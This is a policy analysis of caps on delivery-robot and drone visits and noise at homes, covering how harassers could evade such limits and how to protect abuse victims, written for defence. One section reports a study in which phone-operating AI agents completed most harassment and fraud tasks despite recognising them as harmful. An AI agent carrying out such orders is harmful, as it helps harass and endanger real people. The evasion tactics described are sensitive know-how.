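Sudden sounds annoy people more than steady ones with the same energy. The international standard for describing environmental noise, ISO 1996-1, therefore adds 5 dB to sounds such as slamming car doors and 12 dB to sharper ones such as hammering. The standard does not classify a robot's knock, but even with the full 12 dB, the eight knocks would come to only 47 dB, and more than 500 knocks a day would still be below 65 dB. The adjustment covers only the sharpness of the sound, but the woman inside also learns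 from each knock that somebody has sent a robot to her door again.

Fifteen states and Harris County, Texas, asked a federal appeals court on September 28, 2026, to set aside the FAA's assessment, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FAA’s Nationwide Environmental Review for Drone Package Delivery*. Their petition did not yet give detailed arguments, but their earlier comments suggest they may argue that DNL is inadequate and that the FAA should look more closely at clustered flights, hovering, night operations and each place's background noise. The assessment remains in force in the meantime.

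### Robotaxis that honked at each other

Ground vehicles have caused similar trouble without going to anyone's door. In the summer of 2024, the horns of Waymo's driverless taxis woke people living above a parking lot in San Francisco, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This was reasonable on the street, but in a lot full of cars backing into spaces, they honked at each other. Waymo changed the software after residents complained. In 2025, neighbors of the company's charging lots in Santa Monica complained about reversing beepers that sounded through the night.

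A limit on visits to a door would not have applied to any of this, because the cars were not visiting the neighbors. The operator has to count sounds where people hear them. For a depot, that means choosing the nearest homes and counting every honk and beep that reaches them. A car should still honk to prevent a collision, but if that happens forty times in one night, the operator has a layout or software problem to fix.

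### A combined rule

An operator can cover these cases by combining a loudness ceiling, an event count and quiet hours. Like the limits on visits, the figures below are starting points for a trial, and no experiment has established them.

- **Ceiling.** Chimes, spoken messages and other sounds that the operator chooses should stay below a maximum of 60 dB at the nearest window. Motors and propellers may reach 70 dB, which is roughly what DroneXL gives for Amazon's drone 75 feet from its landing pad. Collision warnings are exempt from the ceiling but still count as events.
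- **Count.** Each permitted visit may include two noise events, such as a chime on arrival and one reminder, so a door with a cap of five visits hears at most ten a day. No home should have more than 20 drones pass overhead in a day.
- **Quiet hours.** The quiet hours for visits, 21:00 to 9:00, also cover avoidable noise at or over homes, apart from emergencies.

The rule for quiet hours has to be a ban. Counting each night event as ten, as DNL does, only uses up the day's allowance faster, and a harasser who wants to wake somebody would gladly use all of it on four visits at night.

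Drones also need their own counting unit. The ten-second rule for separating noise events suits horns and beepers, but it would count a single 90-second hover as nine events. It is simpler to count each pass or delivery once and account for its loudness under the ceiling.

Every pattern in the next table stays below 65 dB for the day. The drone figures use the same distances and sound levels as above, and the siren is a made-up example.

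| Pattern in one day | DNL | What the combined rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Eight knocks, 90 minutes apart, from 8:00 | 35 dB | Five, or one if a single outside sender orders them all |
| 41 drone deliveries by day | 64.9 dB | Five |
| Four drone deliveries at night | 64.8 dB | None |
| 52 drones passing at 200 feet by day | 31.5 dB | Twenty |
| One ten-second siren at 100 dB by day | 60.6 dB | None |

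The siren is the reason for the ceiling, since a count alone would let it through as one event.

The limit of 20 passes would cost a drone company the most. DroneXL reports that Amazon's Richardson hub was filling about 150 orders a day, or 300 passes counting the flights out and back. Suppose people notice a drone within 300 feet on either side of its path. If Amazon spread its flights evenly in every direction, a home half a mile from the hub would get about 11 passes a day, well within the limit. At the 1,000 deliveries a day that the FAA has allowed there, the home would get about 72. The limit would therefore hold the hub to roughly 275 deliveries a day, or fewer in practice, because a hospital's no-fly zone already restricts the routes. Amazon could raise that number by sending more flights over shops and offices, as it has begun to do.

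Residents can check a count of drones more easily than a total of sound energy. Pace and Puri counted drones with trackers they had set up themselves, whereas measuring a DNL takes a calibrated meter and a way to separate the sound of drones from that of lawn mowers. Sidewalk delivery robots would need to broadcast a signal similar to the drones' before residents could count them this way.

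## How harassers get round a limit, and what closes each gap

Limits on visits and noise stop someone who keeps repeating one order to one door. A harasser who notices the limits can slow down, open more accounts, pick another address or get other people to send the robots. Stalkers have already used all these methods with phone calls, pizza orders and dating profiles. Of the real cases below, only a crowd of robotaxis in San Francisco involved robots. The others show what harassers try, but how well a robot limit would have worked against them is an inference.

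### Staying just under the limit

In early 2025 J. Michelle Childs, a federal appeals judge in Washington, received seven pizzas she had not ordered. Hawkins reports in *Fake pizza orders sent to judges seen as threat to judicial safety* that the first came in February, soon after she had ruled against the Trump administration, and that some of the others followed her public remarks about threats to judges. Seven visits in a few months would stay within any daily or weekly cap, yet Childs and her husband now question delivery people through a doorbell camera instead of opening the door.

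A longer window reduces the number of visits a patient harasser can send. The suggested trial limit of two visits a week for each outside sender allows 104 a year. Adding a limit of four in any 90 days would reduce that to about 16. The operator would then have to keep records of senders for three months instead of a week. A friend who sent soup every week during an illness would also hit the limit, unless the resident had approved her.

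Letting the resident set the limit to zero works better. If Childs had been able to refuse unordered food after the first pizza, and every company had respected the refusal, the other six would not have come. The refusal should cover all outside senders, because a harasser can get round a block on one account by opening another.

The drawback is that welcome surprises, such as flowers from a friend, have to wait for the resident's approval. Approval requests can also become a form of harassment, so the operator should collect them into one message a day and let the resident turn that message off too.

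### Splitting visits among accounts and companies

Suppose each account may send three visits a day. A harasser with four accounts at each of three operators can send 36 visits to one door:

```
4 accounts × 3 operators × 3 visits = 36
```

If each operator counts by door rather than by account, the harasser gains nothing from extra accounts and the total falls to nine. A counter shared by all the operators lowers it to three. The shared counter is the hardest step to arrange, because competing companies have to report to a common system and trust whoever runs it.

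The trial limits allow 20 visits a week to each door, and a harasser would need ten accounts to reach that total. If three operators don't share a counter, he could spread 30 accounts across them and send 60 visits a week.

New accounts can cost almost nothing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* (2026), prosecutors allege that a man contacted a woman at least 40 times between August 3 and September 23, 2026, from an ever-changing series of phone numbers that he got free from apps. An operator that checks new customers only by texting a code to their phone would hardly slow down someone who can get numbers this way.

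Forty contacts in 52 days is less than one a day. If they had been robot visits, the weekly sender limit would have allowed about 15, provided the operator knew that one person was behind them. If the software had treated each new number as a new customer, it would have allowed nearly all of them, except any late at night.

Some harassers use the names of real people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South Carolina Man Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison for Interstate Stalking* (2018) describes a man who used other people's identities to place false food orders online, which caused his victim substantial emotional distress. Counting orders by account would have attributed his orders to the people he impersonated.

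Operators can count accounts that share a payment card or a device as one sender. They can also make a new account wait a month before sending a robot to anyone else's address. Under the first rule, a family that shares a card also shares one limit. Under the second, new customers can't send a birthday present by robot in their first month.

### AI agents that place the orders

Consumers can now buy AI agents that browse, order and pay for them. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing in ordinary apps. On real phones, five agents attempted 50 tasks that break Chinese rules on harassment, fraud and similar abuses. Human reviewers approved each step and blocked the final harmful one. Four agents completed at least 78% of the tasks, and the fifth, which used GPT-5.4-medium, refused 76%.

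In separate trials, three commercial models ordered and paid for products that are dangerous when combined. Newer models may refuse more of these tasks, but any model would have little reason to refuse an order for soup.

One small agent averaged 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person. At those speeds, 36 orders would take the agent 35 minutes and a person 47. More importantly, the man can put his attention elsewhere because he no longer has to place the orders himself. He could also tell the agent to try again whenever the cap allows another order.

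AI agents weaken limits counted per account but do not affect limits counted per door. An operator should count an agent's orders against the person it acts for. The company that runs the agent could also keep its own count, because it can see when one customer uses three delivery companies to reach the same stranger's address. The company's count would not cover an open model that a harasser runs on his own computer, a problem that Sun and colleagues leave unsolved.

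### Moving to another door

Harassers often extend a campaign to the victim's family. Riccardi (2025) reports in *Judges who rule against Trump are getting ‘pizza doxings’* that somebody sent pizzas to the home of Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Washington State, and to the homes of his two adult children in different cities. The orders were in the name of Daniel Anderl, whom a gunman posing as a deliveryman had murdered at the home of his mother, Judge Esther Salas. Lasnik took them as a threat to his children's lives. A limit that counts visits separately for each door would have started from zero at each of the three homes.

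A limit that counted visits per person instead of per address would also cover robots sent to other places where the resident spends time, such as her workplace or her parents' house. She could register these addresses along with her home, and they would share one limit. But the people at the other addresses would have to agree, and anyone who stole the list would learn where to find her.

The list would also miss places she visits only occasionally. In a 2024 Oregon Court of Appeals case, a man who couldn't reach a woman by phone sent pizzas to the friend's house where she was staying. He called it a prank, but the court accepted that the delivery was alarming because she learned from it that he was tracking her, and because he had a history of controlling and aggressive behavior.

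A harasser can also send robots to neighboring doors, where the victim can still see and hear them. Counting noise at the homes where people hear it helps with the knocks. A cap on visits to the whole street is of limited help, because it has to allow for busy days. If ten neighboring doors each average 1.5 legitimate visits a day, the street averages 15. A cap of 25 would refuse a legitimate visit on about two days a year, but on an average day it would leave the harasser ten visits.

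Limiting each outside sender to two visits a week across the whole street is better. This would inconvenience someone who sends leaflets to every member of a local club, so the operator would need a way to approve such senders in advance.

### Fifty robotaxis on one street

In July 2025, fifty people gathered on a dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered Waymo robotaxis at once. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes the organizer, software engineer Riley Walz, calling it the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in total.

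Each of the fifty people had ordered only one car, so none would have exceeded a limit per account. A limit per car would also have failed, because the fleet had plenty of others to send. Customers can ask for a robotaxi at many points along a street, so even a limit per door might have missed most of the orders. Only a count for the whole street would have included all fifty orders.

After a prankster got 50 Waymos to come to one San Francisco street, Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning, which also stopped neighbors from getting a ride. The cars and the ordering system worked as designed, although Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos*, treats the episode as a security weakness in robotaxis. A cap on how many cars could be on the street at once would have kept some service running, with later customers in a queue.

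A cap on the number of cars sent to a street needs exceptions. Walz compared the demand to the end of a big concert, and a cap would strand a real concert audience unless the operator knew about the event. In San Francisco nobody was the target, and the few other drivers laughed. The same fifty orders outside one person's house at night would be frightening, but the operator couldn't tell the two cases apart by the number of orders alone.

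### Waiting instead of knocking

A robot can stand on the sidewalk opposite a house for six hours without causing a noise event. If it stays more than a few meters from the door, this doesn't count as an approach either. But the resident can see it from her window all afternoon, and if it has a camera, she may assume somebody is watching her.

The counter can treat waiting like a long sound, adding another approach for every ten minutes a robot stays within sight of a home it has no order to visit. Six hours would then count as about 36 approaches. A robot from an outside sender would have to leave after the first ten minutes, because the sender must wait three days before the next visit. The rule needs an exception for breakdowns, and operators would lose some convenient places to park between jobs.

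Driving past a home repeatedly is harder to limit, because driving past does not count as an approach. The operator could count a robot's third pass of the same home within an hour, on the same order, as an approach. The threshold cannot be two, because every robot delivering on a dead-end street passes homes once in each direction.

### Visitors who mean no harm

A harasser can use a false advertisement to send honest strangers to a victim, as happened with the golf-cart "prank" in the Massachusetts case. Matthew Herrick, a New York man, said his former boyfriend did this to him on the dating app Grindr. C.A. Goldberg's *First Amended Complaint* (2017), filed in Herrick's lawsuit against the company, alleges that fake profiles in his name brought as many as 16 men a day to his home and workplace, where they demanded sex.

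Herrick alleged that about 1,100 users had answered the profiles in six months. He also alleged that he and others had complained about 100 times, and that Grindr had told him it could block profiles only if he reported them one by one. Caproni (2018) summarized these allegations in *Opinion and Order* and dismissed all of the claims. According to Reason (2019), the former boyfriend created another profile each time the company blocked one.

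Herrick suggested in his complaint that Grindr could have used *geofencing*, which checks whether an account is connected to a particular place, to find impersonators linked to his address or his former boyfriend's. Caproni held that a federal law shielded the company from liability for what its users had posted, and she did not rule on whether geofencing would have worked. The same defense would protect a robot operator less well, because sending a machine to somebody's door involves more than publishing a customer's words.

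If the 16 visitors had been robots, a cap of five a day at each of Herrick's two addresses would have allowed at most ten visits a day. A refusal recorded against both addresses would have blocked them all, however many profiles his former boyfriend created.

A harasser can also use delivery companies that are acting in good faith. *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* describes an online version of this attack, in which software poses as the victim and fills in forms on a great many honest websites. Each site sends her something or phones her, until her mailbox is full and her provider rejects real mail. With delivery robots, the forms would request samples, catalogs or meals. Each company would make only a few deliveries, believing that she had asked for them.

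A count of visits to each door, shared between companies, would limit the total number of visits. Asking the resident to confirm an order before a company's first visit would stop most of the harassment. Mailing lists do this when they ask a new subscriber to click a link. Confirmation adds a step to every first order, and some customers will miss the message and not get their food.

### Using up the resident's allowance

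A harasser can also use the cap to cut off the victim's own deliveries. Suppose he controls ten accounts, and the cap allows five visits a day, at least 30 minutes apart, and 20 a week. If he sends robots at 9:00, 9:30, 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00, the cap blocks everything the resident orders until the next morning. After four such days he has used up the weekly limit, and no robot may come for the next three. A resident who normally gets 1.5 deliveries a day would lose about ten a week while receiving 20 visits she did not want.

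A harasser may not have to send any robots. The cap should count each visit when it is booked, so a booking takes up a place until the sender cancels it. If the cap is five visits a day, a harasser can book all five for tomorrow and cancel them at the last minute, blocking other deliveries without paying for any.

Websites have the same problem when they lock an account after several wrong passwords, because anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. A suggestion published by ARIN, a North American registry of internet addresses, calls this a "fairly trivial" attack on its own login page, which locked accounts after five failures. It proposes a higher limit and a longer wait after each failure. For devices that open with a PIN, NIST, the US standards agency, allows at most ten wrong entries in a row. The user then has to log in with a different device or method, so an attacker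 can block one way of logging in but not all of them.

The equivalent at a door is to reserve some visits for the resident. Outside senders together might be allowed at most two of the five daily visits and six of the weekly 20. A harasser could then send no more than six visits a week, however many accounts he had, and the resident would still have 14. If a household normally gets one wanted visit from an outsider every five days, then by the Erlang formula these limits would refuse only about one such visit a year.

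The operator should also count late cancellations against the sender's two visits a week, and reserve slots for outsiders no more than about an hour ahead. A sender could still schedule flowers for a birthday, but without a guaranteed time.

Separate allowances work only if the operator knows which orders come from the resident. It can confirm her address by sending a code there by post and asking her to enter it in the app. Shops would have to pass proof of her order to the operator, or her orders would count as an outsider's. A former partner who lived there may still have the login, so residents need an easy way to remove people from the household's account.

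A harasser could also cut off a resident's deliveries by making a false request to stop them, which is easier than filling the cap. The operator should require the same proof of residence for any request that blocks the resident's own orders. A request to stop visits from outsiders can take effect at once, because a false one does less damage and the resident can reverse it.

### A robot whose owner removes the limit

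A robot's owner may be able to reset its counter, change its clock or replace its software. Manufacturers can make this harder by restricting the robot to approved software and keeping the count on their own servers. These measures would also make it harder for owners to repair or adapt their robots, and a skilled owner might still get round them. Sinha and colleagues warn that an outsider could send unauthorized movement commands over a compromised connection. The robot might then be used to harass somebody without its owner's knowledge.

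Once a harasser has removed the limit from a robot, only people and equipment outside the robot can count its visits. A doorbell camera can count them, and a signal like the one drones broadcast would make the robot easier to identify. But the signal would also let anyone nearby follow a law-abiding household's robot around town.

The harasser does give up some protection by using his own machine, because he can no longer hide behind a delivery company.

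### Which count would have caught the real cases

The next table applies the trial limits to each delivery or visit as if a robot had made it. It includes one more case. In August 2019, eBay employees harassed a couple in Natick, Massachusetts, who published a newsletter about the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former eBay Employees Sentenced for Aggressive Cyberstalking Campaign*, the employees ordered live spiders, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath, a book on surviving the death of a spouse and a late-night pizza to the couple's home. The department's *Six Former eBay Employees Charged with Aggressive Cyberstalking Campaign Targeting Natick Couple* also lists a box of live cockroaches.

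| Case | Pattern | Counting key that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Childs | Seven pizzas in a few months, from several vendors and an app | None, because the numbers were too low |
| Judge Lasnik | Pizzas to three homes in different cities | The person visited, if the family had registered all three, and only after the first few |
| Orders naming Daniel Anderl | About two dozen nationwide | The recipient's name, counted across all companies |
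| San Francisco robotaxis | Fifty cars, one for each account | The street |
| eBay deliveries | At least six in about a month | None, though quiet hours would have stopped the late-night pizza |
| South Carolina food orders | False orders in other people's names | The door, if there were enough of them |
| Herrick | Up to 16 visitors a day at home and work | The door, at both addresses |
| Changing phone numbers | At least 40 contacts in 52 days | The sender, if the operator had linked the accounts |

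The count of two dozen orders comes from Salas, whom CBS News interviewed for *Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"*. She told Riccardi that the US Marshals Service knew of more than 100 unwanted deliveries to federal judges and their families since 2024, counting orders placed in any name.

Counting visits per door is still the most useful way to limit a large number of visits, such as those Herrick received. But the people who harassed Childs and the couple in Natick needed only a handful of deliveries, and a cap low enough to stop those would also block grocery deliveries.

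### Controls that look at more than numbers

Under a cap of one visit a day, the single permitted visit can be enough to frighten someone. In Rogin and Anderson's *Federal judges describe violent threats amid dehumanizing attacks from political leaders*, Judge John McConnell of Rhode Island describes a single pizza that came to his home in Daniel Anderl's name. SPARC's *Pattern of Behavior*, a guide from a stalking-prevention center, gives the example of a woman who moves away from an abusive former boyfriend and is terrified when he sends roses to her new address, because they show that he has found her.

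Four other controls use information that a counter lacks.

| Gap left by the cap | Resident's stop request | Check of the visit's purpose | Identity check on the sender | Review of the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frightening visit | Only if she made it beforehand | Sometimes | Deters some senders | Comes too late |
| A few visits a month | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Many false accounts | Yes, if it covers all outsiders | Rarely | Yes | Often |
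| Visits to friends and relatives | Only where they make one too | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Honest companies or strangers | Yes | Yes, if they ask the resident | Only for whoever placed the order | Yes |
| A robot with its limit removed | No | No | No | Only from outside reports |

**A stop request** gives the most protection for the least effort. The operator does not have to decide whether the sender is malicious, because the resident has said she does not want the visits. A woman with a restraining order could make the request before the first robot came, which is the only reliable way to stop a first visit. But some victims will not know they can refuse, or will fear that refusing may provoke the sender. An abuser who lives in the house can also approve his own orders.

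**A check of the visit's purpose** can catch some orders at the first attempt. Software could detect that nobody called Daniel Anderl lived at the judges' addresses and send the resident a query before sending a robot. The same check would also flag legitimate deliveries to houseguests and people who have recently changed their names. An order's contents are harder to judge because most funeral wreaths go to people who want them, and a sender can always lie about the reason for the visit.

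AI models can help with this check, but they produce many false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested models that classified tasks as harmful or harmless using only the user's instruction. The models wrongly flagged 9% to 11% of harmless tasks and missed at most 3.5% of harmful ones. If one robot order in 10,000 were harassment, they would flag roughly 900 to 1,100 innocent orders for each real case. They would probably also miss far more than 3.5% of the harassment, because an order to knock on a door and come back sounds harmless.

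The same study supports giving the check to a separate model, because an agent may carry out an order even if it can recognize the danger. When asked whether the tasks were harmful, GPT-5.4-medium recognized 96.5% of them, but when told to carry them out, it refused only 37.9% at the first step.

**Identity checks** make false accounts harder to create. The eBay employees used an anonymous email account and a prepaid debit card, and an operator that required verified identification would have blocked both or left investigators a name. Asking for identification without verifying it isn't enough, since the man in South Carolina could supply many names. The man with the knocking robot might pass any identity check, because he may want his former partner to know who sent it.

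The identity check also excludes people who have no suitable documents, and it creates a store of personal data that others may steal. A woman hiding from a stalker may need to order food under another name. Requiring identification only from people who send robots to someone else's address would exempt her and most other customers.

**Review of the whole pattern** can connect visits that would look ordinary at any one address or to any one company. In the judges' case, each pizzeria saw only an ordinary order, and people made the connection. Childs mentioned her first pizza at a meeting of judges, and a couple of weeks later she heard that the marshals were looking into similar deliveries.

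Reviewers need records from many places to do this. The US Senate has passed a bill to create a repository of threats against federal and state judges, and Straight Arrow News' *From pizza intimidation to murder attempts, American judges are under attack* reports that none exists for state judges. Other residents have no marshals to compare reports for them, so the operators of a shared counter would have to do it. Sinha and colleagues observe that when safety depends heavily on context, the harm tends to appear later. A reviewer therefore needs months of history, which the operator could limit to doors where somebody has complained.

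Harassers can also mislead reviewers. One of the eBay employees prepared a false list of suspects to give to the Natick police. Before drawing conclusions from the records, a reviewer should ask the resident whether she knows the sender and wants the visits, because a delivery company's files are unlikely to explain why a bouquet would frighten her.

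## Legitimate repeated tasks, and what to do when the limit is reached

Some robots have good reason to come to the same door many times a day. The suggested trial limits of five visits a day and 20 a week suit a house with one household, but they are too low for the street door of a block of flats.

Suppose the block has 100 flats and each receives 1.5 visits a day, the busy-household average used to set the cap. The street door then gets 150 visits a day, and a cap of five would block 145 of them, or 97%. Raising the cap alone would not help much, because the 30-minute cooldown allows at most 24 visits a day outside the quiet hours of 21:00 to 9:00.

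Some buildings already come close to 150 a day. Beijing Yunji Technology, whose robots work mainly inside hotels and other large buildings, reports in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that delivery riders at about 100 apartment properties can scan a code and hand the last leg of the trip to a robot. The busiest property handles more than 1,000 orders a week, or about 143 a day.

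Meal deliveries alone can fill the cap. *Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems* (2023), a planning study set in Manhattan, estimates from average spending that a person who uses food delivery places 0.15 orders a day, or about one a week. If each of the 100 flats had one such person, the lobby would receive 15 meal orders a day in addition to parcels. An office of 200 such people could receive 30 a day, mostly around noon, if they had all their meals sent to work.

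### Other tasks that a flat cap stops

In the first half of 2026, each active Beijing Yunji Technology robot averaged 74 tasks a day. At that rate, a robot limited to five visits a day would reach its limit in about an hour and a half. A hotel should instead count visits to each room and reset the count when a new guest checks in.

Hospitals rely on repetition even more. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* reports that Moxi hospital robots had made more than 1.25 million deliveries across more than 25 hospitals by 2025, or roughly 50,000 per hospital. Staff receive these deliveries as part of their work, so limiting arrivals at the ward would protect nobody. A limit on knocks and tones outside patients' rooms at night could still be useful.

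The table applies the trial limits to five other tasks. The prompt schedule follows that of the busiest family in the reminder-robot trial, and the other schedules are invented.

| Task | Schedule | Effect of the trial limits |
|---|---|---|
| Home care | Four visits a day | No visits on the sixth and seventh days |
| Medication prompts | Six a day, including 7:00 and 22:00 | No early or late prompts, and none at all on the sixth and seventh days |
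| Security patrol | Six checks of a shop door between 21:00 and 9:00 | No checks |
| Second attempt | The same evening, after nobody answered | An outside sender waits three days |
| Evacuation warning | Knocks at 3:00 until somebody answers | No visit, although the noise rule exempts emergencies |

Patrols can also break the rule against driving past a home repeatedly. A robot that circles an estate every 20 minutes passes each home three times an hour, and the third pass counts as an approach.

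### Raising the limit without removing it

The cap for a block of flats should be far lower than the household cap multiplied by the number of households, which would allow 500 visits a day for 100 flats, because the flats will not all be busy on the same day. Under the Poisson model, a cap of 183 visits a day would be enough for the whole building on all but about 0.4% of days, much the same as a cap of five at one house.

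Clustered orders need a higher limit. If one day in ten is a busy day for each flat, as in the earlier example, and the busy days fall independently, the figure rises to about 205. If every flat had its busy day on the same date, say before a holiday, the building would receive about 600 visits, so the operator should raise the limit in advance for such dates.

A building cap of 183 leaves room for 33 unwanted visits on an average day. Each flat therefore also needs its own cap of five, and the 30-minute cooldown should apply to each flat rather than to the street door. Robots can already reach individual rooms. *Hierarchical Building-Floo-Room Framework for Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Delivery in Large-Scale Buildings* (2026) describes field trials of a robot that operates access controls and elevators, travels to the right room and releases the parcel from a locker. A harasser might invent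 a "Flat 101" to get a new allowance, but this fails if the software accepts only official property numbers.

Exemptions by task type are easy to abuse, because a harasser can call any errand "medicine". An operator should instead exempt organizations it has checked, such as a pharmacy or a care agency, and only for the number of visits they need. If a care plan calls for four visits a day, the agency gets four in addition to the household's usual five. A landlord could likewise arrange security patrols for the entrances, but should not be able to approve them for a tenant's own door, because the landlord could use nightly "patrols" to drive the tenant out.

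**A second attempt** should happen at a time the resident chooses. If the robot automatically came back whenever nobody answered, a harasser's two visits a week would become four because the resident was too frightened to open the door.

**An emergency override** has to ignore every limit, which makes it the most dangerous exemption. A false fire warning at 3:00 a.m. would frighten a resident far more than an ordinary knock. Only emergency services and verified building alarms should be able to trigger the override, for a stated area and a short time, and a person should review each use afterward. The operator can't reserve the override for warnings that cover many homes, because a carbon monoxide leak may affect only one.

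### When the person who agrees is the abuser

Residents who want more visits should be able to agree to a higher limit. But the operator receives that agreement through an account, and can't tell who in the home is using the account or whether the other residents agree.

*Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse* (Winkle and Mulvihill, 2024) sets out a typology of robot-facilitated abuse to help designers assess the risks. The University of Bristol, in *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm*, describes the typology as covering coercive control within intimate spaces. It applies most obviously to partners, but the university suggests it could also be relevant to social care. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes coercive control in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* as an ongoing, repetitive and cumulative pattern rather than a single act. It can be hard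 to recognize when the abuser uses ordinary devices and apps.

A higher limit could help an abuser build such a pattern. A man could raise the household's limit to 40 visits a day and have a robot knock on his partner's bedroom door all afternoon, labeling each knock a medication prompt. A son who manages his mother's care robot could do the same to her. The people who most need a care exemption often depend on the person who set it up.

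Abusers already use simpler devices in this way. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) reports 39 instances of abuse through internet-connected devices, collected in a study that interviewed 17 advocates and three victims. Seven interviewees described abusers who disrupted the home, for example by changing the temperature, playing content on a television or talking through a speaker. In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake. A California State Assembly analysis describes victims who kept hearing the doorbell ring when nobody was there.

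Stephenson and colleagues collected a case that closely resembles that of the man with the knocking robot. A court had barred an abuser from the family home, and he used the smart speaker's account to have deliveries sent there. The police treated this as a breach of his conditions, and he faced further charges of bail jumping. A robot operator would have counted those deliveries as the household's own orders and given them the larger allowance. An operator's limits on outside senders can work against someone who has moved out or been barred by a court only after the operator removes him from the account.

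An outsider can also pose as the resident. Mailing a code to the address stops a stranger but may not stop a former partner who still has a key to the mailbox. Any robot that visits under a raised limit should therefore have a stop button that anyone at the door can press without logging in. If a prankster presses it, the household only returns to the ordinary limit.

Restricting who can raise a limit is safer than having robots detect abuse, since it requires no recordings. An abuser who controls a robot might gain access to whatever it records. According to *Designing Robots to Help Women* (2024), Winkle and Mulvihill briefly discuss using household sensors or mobile apps to detect abuse but advise caution. Azeem and colleagues also draw on the typology to warn that changes meant to reduce abuse can introduce new harms.

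### Who can withdraw consent, and how quickly

Every adult in the home should have to agree before the limit goes up, but any one of them should be able to bring it back down without giving a reason. The reduction should take effect at once, and robots already on their way should turn back if their visits would exceed the ordinary limit. The operator doesn't need proof of abuse, because a household loses only its extra visits if the reduction was a mistake.

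An abuser could withdraw a household's agreement to visits in order to isolate someone, for example by cancelling a nurse's visits. Withdrawal should therefore cancel only the extra visits that the household agreed to. If visits are for a particular person, such as for care or medication prompts, only that person or someone with legal authority to decide for her should be able to stop them. Since the abuser may have that authority, the care agency should also ask her regularly, in private, whether she wants the visits.

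The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) is a useful but slower model. It lets a survivor of domestic violence or certain other crimes ask a company to cut off an abuser's access to a connected device. Within two business days, the company must do so or explain how to reset the device without a password. The company can't require approval from anyone else with access or notify the abuser. The California State Assembly analysis compares the bill to a federal law that gives mobile phone companies the same two days to separate a survivor's line from a shared contract.

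Two business days is too long to wait for knocking to stop. If a woman made her request on a Friday evening, the company could comply as late as Tuesday, and a limit of 40 visits a day would allow about 160 visits before then. Software can restore the ordinary limit immediately, and the company can still have two business days to deal with the account.

The California law also requires evidence that many victims lack. A survivor must document the abuse, for example with a police report or a restraining order, and show that she has exclusive legal possession or control of the device. Amazon requests both on its *California Device Protection Request* page. A woman who still lives with her abuser will usually struggle to prove exclusive control of a household robot, and she has no legal possession or control of a courier's robot.

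Keeping the request secret may not protect her either. About half of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said an abuser might notice changes to a device. He could then reverse them or retaliate. A man living in the house would notice if 40 visits a day suddenly stopped, even without a notification.

It would help if every raised limit expired after a week, as consent to extra debt collection calls does. The extra visits would then stop without anyone having to withdraw consent, although an abuser could still pressure the victim to renew it. Stephenson and colleagues found that stopping device abuse is "all but impossible" for victims who live with an abusive partner, and an expiry date would not change that.

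*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) reviews research on partner abuse through smart homes and finds that many recommendations for preventing it conflict. For example, if a robot's operator notifies every adult of each change to the limit, an abusive man can't secretly raise it, but he also learns when his partner lowers it. The operator should therefore notify them only of increases. It should also record who raised the limit in a log that nobody in the household can delete, because Stephenson and colleagues found that people who share a device can erase the evidence.

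### Refuse, delay or ask

When an order would exceed the limit, the operator can do several things besides refusing it.

| Response | If it is a wanted meal | If it is a needed medicine | What a harasser could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A refund and no dinner | Possibly a missed dose | Nothing |
| Delay | Cold food, or none until tomorrow | Safe only if it comes before the next dose | A visit later |
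| Send a message instead of knocking | Works if she sees it | Risky if she is asleep or ill | A way to reach her phone |
| Leave it at a pickup point | Works if she can get there | Little use to someone in bed | A place to wait for her |
| Ask a member of staff | May take longer than the meal is worth | Worth the time | A chance to talk staff into it |

The right response depends mainly on who placed the order. If it came from an outside sender, the operator should refuse it. If the resident placed it, the operator can ask her through the app whether she wants one extra visit. With her permission, the robot can leave the food outside without knocking. Using a pickup point should be her choice too, and the sender should never learn where it is or when she collects the item.

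Wrongly refusing a meal delivery mostly wastes money and annoys people. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, quotes Serve Robotics' estimate that human couriers fail to complete at least five of every 1,000 orders, which adds to the cost of refunds. A cap of five visits a day would refuse about eight of a busy household's wanted visits a year, nearly three times that failure rate. If all eight were meals at the average price of $33.89 given in *Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems*, the refunds would total about $270. Quieter households would lose far less, and asking the resident would avoid much of the cost.

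The harm from delaying a medicine delivery depends on how much the person has left. Someone with a week's supply of tablets can wait until tomorrow, but someone who has run out of insulin may end up in hospital. The pharmacy should therefore give each order a time by which the patient needs it. If the next permitted visit would be after that time, the robot should go despite the limit, and staff should phone the patient.

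Even that may not be reliable enough for the most urgent medicines. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes a hospital robot that delivered most medicines, but not controlled drugs or medicines that patients needed immediately. A home delivery service should have a human courier available for such orders.

Asking staff about every order over the limit would take too much time. If 10,000 doors each average 1.5 legitimate visits a day, a cap of five blocks about 210 wanted visits a day. Staff would need nearly 18 hours to review them at five minutes each. They should handle only medicine, care, and cases where the operator can't reach the resident.

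### Matching the allowance to the task

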